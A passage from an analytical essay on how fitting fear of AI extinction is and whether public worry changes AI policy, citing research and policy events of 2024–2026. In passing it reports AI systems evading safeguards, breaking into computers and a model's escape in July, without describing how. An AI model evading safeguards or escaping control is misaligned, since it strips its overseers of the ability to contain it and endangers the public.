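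Fear can be fitting and still be useless. In another of Fritz's examples, a surgeon has finished operating on someone you love, and you must wait five minutes to learn whether it went well. Anxiety is fitting, but it can't change the result. Fritz argues that because countless bad things might happen, anyone who felt all the fitting anxiety would be miserable. This is a good reason for most people not to dread AI all day, even if they accept the 5%, but it doesn't justify feeling almost nothing. Fritz thinks someone would be underreacting if they learned of a significant chance of massive ecological disaster and felt only what they feel when a niece might stub her toe.

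The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1979 that people have a duty to *make* themselves afraid for future generations. Jonas thought that fear for ourselves protects us from dangers that are close, but that protecting people who don't exist yet depends on an "effort of reason and imagination". People can't become frightened just by deciding to, so Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, interprets the duty as one to imagine the danger and let that change how one feels.

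Imagining the danger vividly might help someone who has never really thought about extinction, but it doesn't make people better at judging how likely a danger is. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people were willing to pay more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than against death from "all possible causes", which includes terrorism.

### Should it be a hundred times stronger?

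D'Arms and Jacobson also noted that an emotion can be the right one to feel but too strong or too weak. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people, and a 5% chance of another that kills 80 million. The first would kill a hundred times as many people. It is also a hundred times as dangerous to the average person, who has a 5% risk of dying in it and a 0.05% risk of dying in the second. It might seem to follow that fear of the first should be a hundred times as strong.

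But if fear had to be proportional to deaths, a 5% risk of one child dying would deserve one eight-billionth as much fear as a 5% risk of extinction. A parent whose fear followed this rule would hardly notice that their child was in danger. Giving the child extra weight doesn't solve the problem, because a parent who cared as much about their child as about a million strangers should still be about 8,000 times as afraid of extinction. Parents aren't making a mistake when they panic about a missing child, so the rule must be wrong.

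A better standard allows more than one kind of response. Mason argues in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit* that an emotion's size includes how much attention it commands and how strongly it motivates, as well as how accurately it represents its object. Someone who correctly felt that a danger was mild but could think of nothing else would be overreacting. By the same reasoning, someone who is only slightly afraid of AI but regularly thinks about the danger and acts on it could be responding more fittingly than someone who panics for an evening and then forgets about it.

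*On Keeping Things in Proportion* separates how important something is, meaning which attitudes fit it, from how much it is worth promoting. Given that distinction, preventing extinction could be worth a hundred times as much money as preventing a smaller disaster, without extinction deserving a hundred times the dread. Fear has physical limits that spending doesn't, since a heart rate can't rise a hundredfold. It seems enough to fear extinction more than the smaller disaster.

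### What fear does to probabilities

Feelings also track probability badly. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving an imaginary electric shock described as "short, painful, but not dangerous" (quoted in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*). People would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, they would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, so $7 is roughly 70 times too much.

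Emotion may not be the only reason people neglect probability. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued in 2010 that people can easily multiply $20 by 1%, but have no number to multiply when the outcome isn't money. Still, experiments with real electric shocks suggest that fear itself is insensitive to probability. While people waited for a possible shock, their heart rate and sweating depended on how strong it would be, but hardly at all on how likely it was, unless the chance was zero.

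The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he finds it in the public's reactions to abandoned waste dumps, a pesticide used on apples, and anthrax. It would be a serious problem for anyone who judges AI risk by how frightened they feel. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% and Evan Hubinger's estimate of above 10% could justify very different policies but might frighten a reader about equally.

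Fear can also affect estimates of risk. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research in which fearful people judged risks more pessimistically, and in which reading a sad newspaper article made people think floods and diseases were more likely to kill. Fear could therefore raise a person's estimate of AI risk, and they could then point to the estimate as the reason for their fear. People who spend all day among worried colleagues should be especially wary of this.

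Officials can neglect probability too. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said after the September 11 attacks that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to treat it as a certainty in its response. A 1% chance of nuclear terrorism deserves a lot of effort, but treating it as a certainty can justify almost anything, including actions that create larger risks.

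### Driving instead of flying

After the September 11 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is much more dangerous per mile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2004 that this caused about 350 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2001, more than the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. In 2006 he estimated about 1,500 extra deaths over a year. In 2009 Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and perhaps 2,300 altogether.

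These are estimates of how many people would have died if the attacks hadn't happened, which nobody can observe. In 2009, Jenny Su and colleagues found that road deaths rose in the Northeast, as did citations involving alcohol or drugs, and suggested that some people may have died because drivers were under stress rather than because they avoided planes. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 by comparing states, and found that driving increased more where people had more cars and highways available. Longer airport queues probably put some travelers off flying as well. The total is uncertain, but avoiding planes probably killed at least some people.

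The drivers weren't necessarily foolish, since nobody knew in October 2001 whether more hijackings were coming. If they made a mistake, it was to think about the danger of flying without thinking about the danger of driving. Sunstein, in *The Paralyzing Principle*, makes this objection to extreme precaution in general. Every option carries some risk, so a rule against taking any risk would forbid them all, including doing nothing. Somebody frightened of AI could make the same mistake by supporting a law that stopped the most careful laboratory but not its competitors, or by opposing any pause out of fear of China.

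### Citizens and officials

For a citizen, emotional calibration could mean being worried enough to find out about the danger and to act when there is something useful to do. Fritz notes that anxiety tends to make people gather information and decide more cautiously. The worry should also respond to evidence, though it needn't rise and fall in exact proportion to expected deaths. If a treaty halved the risk, or new tests showed that a feared ability didn't exist, a calibrated citizen would feel some relief.

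Between those occasions, they don't need to stay frightened. A monthly donation goes out whatever mood the donor is in, and a voter can decide in a calm moment how much weight to give AI in the next election. Carlsmith's argument about predictable updating doesn't require them to stay afraid either, because it is about estimates rather than feelings.

Fear matters less for officials, and procedure matters more, because they make decisions for millions of people and have staff to do the calculations. They can decide in advance how they will respond to particular evidence. For example, a government could require a company to suspend testing whenever a model escaped from a sealed test, until outside investigators had explained how it happened. Officials who set that rule before an emergency would be less likely to ignore an escape or overreact to it. The national security specialists whom Tkeshelashvili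 and colleagues surveyed complained that the American government had no such procedure for AI.

But procedures cover only dangers somebody has already thought of, and alarm can lead an official to ask about others. Reagan's reaction to *WarGames* was useful because he asked General Vessey whether the plot was realistic, then waited a week for the answer.

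## Does public worry change policy?

Reagan asked about computer security because a film had worried him, not because of pressure from voters. Campaigners can't count on a film having that effect again, so most of them hope that worried voters will push governments to act. Large majorities of Americans already want AI to develop more slowly and want AI companies to meet independent safety standards. Whether these views change policy depends on how much governments respond to public opinion, which political scientists have studied for decades.

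### Do governments do what the public wants?

In *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies and found that public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the tests. The effect was larger on issues people cared about. Burstein later argued that such estimates were too high because pollsters mostly ask about prominent issues, which leads researchers to mostly study the issues on which politicians have the most reason to listen. In a random sample of proposals before Congress, he found many that pollsters had never asked about.

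Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien compared public opinion with government spending in the United States, Britain and Canada for *Degrees of Democracy* (2010). They describe the public as a thermostat. When people tell a pollster that the government should do more, they are comparing what they want with what they think they have:

demand for more = preferred level − current level

Suppose voters want AI regulation at 60 on some scale and the current level is 20, so their demand for more is 40. If the government raises the level to 35, demand falls to 25, even though voters still want 60. Soroka and Wlezien found that spending tended to follow public demand and that demand then tended to fall, especially in areas people cared about, such as health. If AI works the same way, a weak law could relieve much of the pressure for a strong one, provided voters noticed it.

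The best-known pessimistic result comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They compared responses to 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, with what the federal government then did. Once they accounted for what affluent people and interest groups wanted, the average citizen's opinion had almost no detectable influence. Even when 80% of the public favored a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

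The "affluent" in this study are people at the 90th percentile of income, and they usually want the same things as everyone else. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by J. Alexander Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, reanalyzed the data and found that the middle class and the affluent disagreed on only 185 of the proposals. The affluent got their way on 53% of those and the middle class on 47%. Other critics, including Omar Bashir, doubt that the statistics can separate the influence of two groups with such similar opinions. The finding that even very popular changes often fail is more secure, because it doesn't depend on separating the two groups' influence.

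Well-off people seem to share the wider public's preference for AI regulation that puts safety first, but less strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals, which varied at random in whether they prioritised safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. They chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, about four times the gap for either of the other two features. People with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs also preferred safety, but by a smaller margin.

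Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which emphasizes innovation and leaves much to companies, fits these preferences worst, including those of Americans. But the proposals in their study were about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so people might choose differently if the subject were extinction.

### Why agreement isn't enough

A politician can safely ignore a majority whose votes don't depend on the issue. Suppose that in a district of 100,000 voters, 80,000 support an AI safety law and 10,000 oppose it. If one supporter in 100 would change their vote because of the law, backing it gains 800 votes. If one opponent in ten would, perhaps because they work in the industry, backing it loses 1,000. A politician who cares only about re-election should therefore vote against the law, even though supporters outnumber opponents eight to one.

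*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) studied 39 policies in the American states and found that state policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, though more often on issues that got more attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argued that companies usually win on issues voters aren't following, because legislators then rely on lobbyists for information and face no punishment for the result. AI safety was still an issue voters weren't following in June 2026, when 1% of American voters called AI the country's biggest issue.

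### The freeze and The Day After

The nuclear freeze campaign is the closest precedent for turning fear of extinction into political pressure. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, and about 70% of Americans agreed. In November 1982, eight of the nine states that voted on a freeze approved it. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983, but it voted to fund the new MX missile later that month, and the Senate rejected the freeze that autumn. In 1984 Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it.

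On November 20, 1983, around 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Kansas City. William Adams and colleagues surveyed people before and after the broadcast and found hardly any change in their views on nuclear policy. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed one group of people both before and after it, and also found limited effects. Most viewers presumably already knew that a nuclear war would be terrible, and the film didn't show which policy would prevent one. Three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva because new American missiles were arriving in Europe.

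Reagan had watched the film at Camp David in October. He wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed" and that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". So the film could strengthen his case for both new missiles and negotiation, and he pursued both over the next few years. In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating a class of nuclear missiles.

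The historian Lawrence Wittner largely credits the peace movement for Reagan's turn toward talks. But Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and no deal was possible until Gorbachev came to power in 1985. I think the movement made negotiating more attractive politically but didn't get the freeze it asked for.

### Ozone and the climate

Governments protected the ozone layer without anything like the nuclear freeze movement. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. Americans bought fewer spray cans, and the US government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Ozone never became a leading election issue, but in 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving CFC production.

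Cass Sunstein attributes much of the difference between ozone and climate policy to cost. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), he cites official estimates that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile for the United States even if no other country had joined. For the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, he cites an estimate of $325 billion in American costs and $12 billion in benefits. Economists have since raised their estimates of climate damage a great deal, but a politician in the 1990s could believe the country would lose by acting.

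Climate change has worried far more people than ozone depletion did, and for much longer. Yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by about two-thirds since countries agreed on the first climate treaty in 1992. Public concern has helped persuade many countries to subsidize clean energy, but governments have had to weigh it against the price of fuel.

AI shares one advantage with the ozone problem, because only a few companies make the most advanced systems. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, endorsed limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes. The heads of several AI companies also say they want rules, but their companies have no safer substitute that would earn as much.

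### California and the Senate

California's legislature passed the first major American bill on catastrophic AI risk, SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers and to be able to shut them down. The initiative came from experts and campaigners, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill. Supporters' polls found large majorities in favor, but a poll for the state Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill and described it less favorably, found more people against it than for it.

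Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected in his veto message that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. He may well have believed this, but most voters weren't following the bill, so he also had little to fear from them. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It drew on the advice of an expert group he had convened after the veto.

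In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Polls found the ban unpopular, which probably made the vote easier, though few senators can have expected to lose their seats over it. Governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups led the opposition. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed removing the ban, was especially concerned about children and musicians.

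The dispute continued after the vote. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. McGuire notes in *The Coming AI Backlash* that the White House followed in March 2026 with a policy framework focused on overriding state laws. State lawmakers had introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025.

### An order and a ban in June 2026

The next federal action began with the capabilities of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and considered too dangerous to release generally. The Future of Life Institute reported that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In a British government test, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours.

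By late May, Trump was ready to sign an order on advanced models, and the White House had invited AI executives to the ceremony. He called off the signing after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied against the order overnight, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as something "doomers wanted". Trump signed a very similar order on June 2, but it cut the time the government had to examine a model before its release to other partners from up to 90 days to up to 30.

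The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lets companies choose whether to give the government this access, and officials may not use it to create a licensing system. Most of the order is about protecting computers from hackers, and it doesn't mention extinction. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) still called it a marked change from Trump's largely hands-off approach.

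Ten days later, the Commerce Department took much more forceful action, telling Anthropic on national security grounds to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Anthropic shut off access for every customer to comply. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, after Anthropic added safeguards against misuse for hacking. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

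The government took its strongest action against AI models while voters still ranked AI near the bottom of their priorities. Officials were evidently able to act on their own judgement of the danger without much public pressure.

In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), the technology analyst Adam Thierer offers a less flattering explanation for the administration's actions, suggesting that its priority had become "taking down Anthropic". The request to OpenAI counts somewhat against this, but secrecy makes it hard to judge. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the result as licensing in practice and points out that the administration still hadn't published the framework by mid-October.

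### September's bills and declarations

Coxon's warning reached politicians and the public at the same time, so it is hard to tell who influenced whom. Within about two weeks, several possible 2028 presidential candidates announced plans for AI. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. These politicians will need votes, so public worry is a plausible reason they acted quickly.

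On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that it would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules, and that some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that industry and governments were already calling for a pause on the most advanced development.

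Sanders had been working on AI policy before September. By the spring he had called for a halt to data center construction, and in June he proposed a tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The warning probably affected the timing and ambition of his bill more than his interest in the subject. The bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

Two days earlier, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of advanced models before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and perhaps a new international institution. Germany, Canada and South Africa were represented, but the United States and China were not. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland, cites AI systems that had evaded safeguards and broken into real computers, as well as warnings from scientists and executives,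 but it doesn't mention public opinion.

Leaders rarely admit to following polls, so that omission isn't strong evidence. How the call came about is better evidence. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes heads of government recruiting each other by text message. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that Canada's Mark Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." This looks like elite persuasion, helped by the OpenAI model's escape in July. But Carney could agree so quickly partly because few Canadian voters were likely to object.

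The leaders of major AI companies also made an appeal at the United Nations that week. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the meeting that badly managed AI could endanger "humanity as a whole", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Trump, who had addressed the General Assembly the day before, announced that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence".

### What the midterms changed

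Voters got their clearest chance to decide AI policy themselves in November, when they rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Ballot measures avoid the problem of salience, because everyone who votes on one has to take a position. But people were voting on construction near their homes, and a company that can't build in one county can try another.

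The elections for Congress are harder to interpret. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 races. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its rival, Public First, has large backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, in support of the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

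*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centers with helping Democrats win key races and control of Congress. But Democrats won almost everywhere. According to the blogger Friedman (2026), in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*, they took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, and NBC projected that they would win at least 258 House seats. Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those the pro-safety network supported. If AI policy had decided these races, the pro-safety Republicans should have done noticeably better.

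The most expensive fight over AI safety ended without a clear winner. In June's Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry could still face an opponent in Congress despite Bores's defeat.

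The AI industry's election losses may matter more for what legislators now expect. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs have power in Congress largely because members fear them, and that half their money this time went to losing candidates. The same should apply to AI money, because a member who thinks a super PAC can end their career will vote differently from one who has just watched it fail. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI networks were already changing tactics before election day because of opposition in both parties.

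November's international agreements were weaker than what the September leaders had asked for. On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Two weeks later, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to agree on a global framework within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Diplomats led both efforts, and neither is binding.

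### Voters, insiders or a disaster

People who want stricter AI policy disagree about what will bring it about. Some think widespread public worry is necessary, some would rather persuade a few hundred powerful people, and others expect little to change until there is a crisis.

Persuading insiders has worked best so far. In almost every AI measure since 2024, experts, officials or an alarming incident came before public pressure, as they did with ozone. But most of what insiders achieved was voluntary, temporary or easy to ignore. Three men with access to the president stopped the May order overnight, and most voters never knew the order existed, so they couldn't have punished anyone for stopping it.

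Mass worry has started few policies, but it may still be necessary for expensive ones. Companies and their investors would fight a pause much harder than a rule requiring incident reports, because a pause would cost them enormous sums and reporting costs almost nothing. No government has yet faced voters who ranked AI near the top of their concerns, so nobody knows what such voters could win. The nuclear freeze movement brought far more people onto the streets than AI campaigners have, and it did not get exactly what it asked for, which suggests that these voters might not either.

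The argument that crises change policy rests on examples like the American drug laws. A bill to strengthen them reached Congress in 1933 and stalled for five years. In the autumn of 1937, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, many of them children. In June 1938, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Some officials were referring to this law when they described their plans this spring as an "FDA for AI". The deaths gave Congress a reason to hurry, but it could act quickly only because somebody had already written a bill.

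McGuire warns that a crisis could also produce bad rules. He expects AI to dominate the 2028 presidential election, and argues that the longer Congress waits, the more likely it is to pass hasty laws that protect people poorly and still damage the industry. A bigger problem with waiting is that the first serious accident might be too large to learn from. July's escape was small, and it influenced the September leaders but didn't persuade Congress to pass a law.

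Insiders may be able to bring about modest rules on testing and reporting mostly on their own. I expect a pause or a ban would require both frightened officials and voters who rank AI much higher as an issue than they do now. An accident is the most likely way for both to happen at once.

### If only one party worries

Since 2023, concern about extinction from AI has risen among liberals and stayed flat among conservatives. This divide could make a law less likely even as average concern rises. Suppose 45% of each party is worried, and a law needs support from both. If worry rises to 75% in one party and falls to 35% in the other, the national average rises to 55%, but the second party's support becomes harder to win.

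Americans' views on climate change split along party lines. In 1997 about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with roughly four in ten Republicans. Congress passed its largest climate law in 2022 without any Republican votes, and Republicans repealed much of it three years later.

The division over AI is much shallower so far. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology made no difference to which regulations people preferred. But in an older German survey of 1,506 people, conducted in June 2023, support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the planned European rules were adequate (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025, *Understanding support for AI regulation*). Parties can also still cooperate. Sanders attended a September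 conference on AI alongside Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist.

Democrats can't pass a strict federal law alone, even after their victory. Their projected 258 House seats are 32 short of the 290 they would need to override a veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. For the next two years, such a law will need either Trump's signature or a large number of Republicans willing to defy him.

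Republican worry therefore matters more than the same amount of Democratic worry, and Trump's matters most. Sanders compared the task to Reagan's negotiations with Gorbachev. The Senate approved Reagan's missile treaty by 93 votes to 5, partly because hardly anybody could accuse him of being soft on the Soviet Union. An agreement with China would have a similar advantage if Trump negotiated it.
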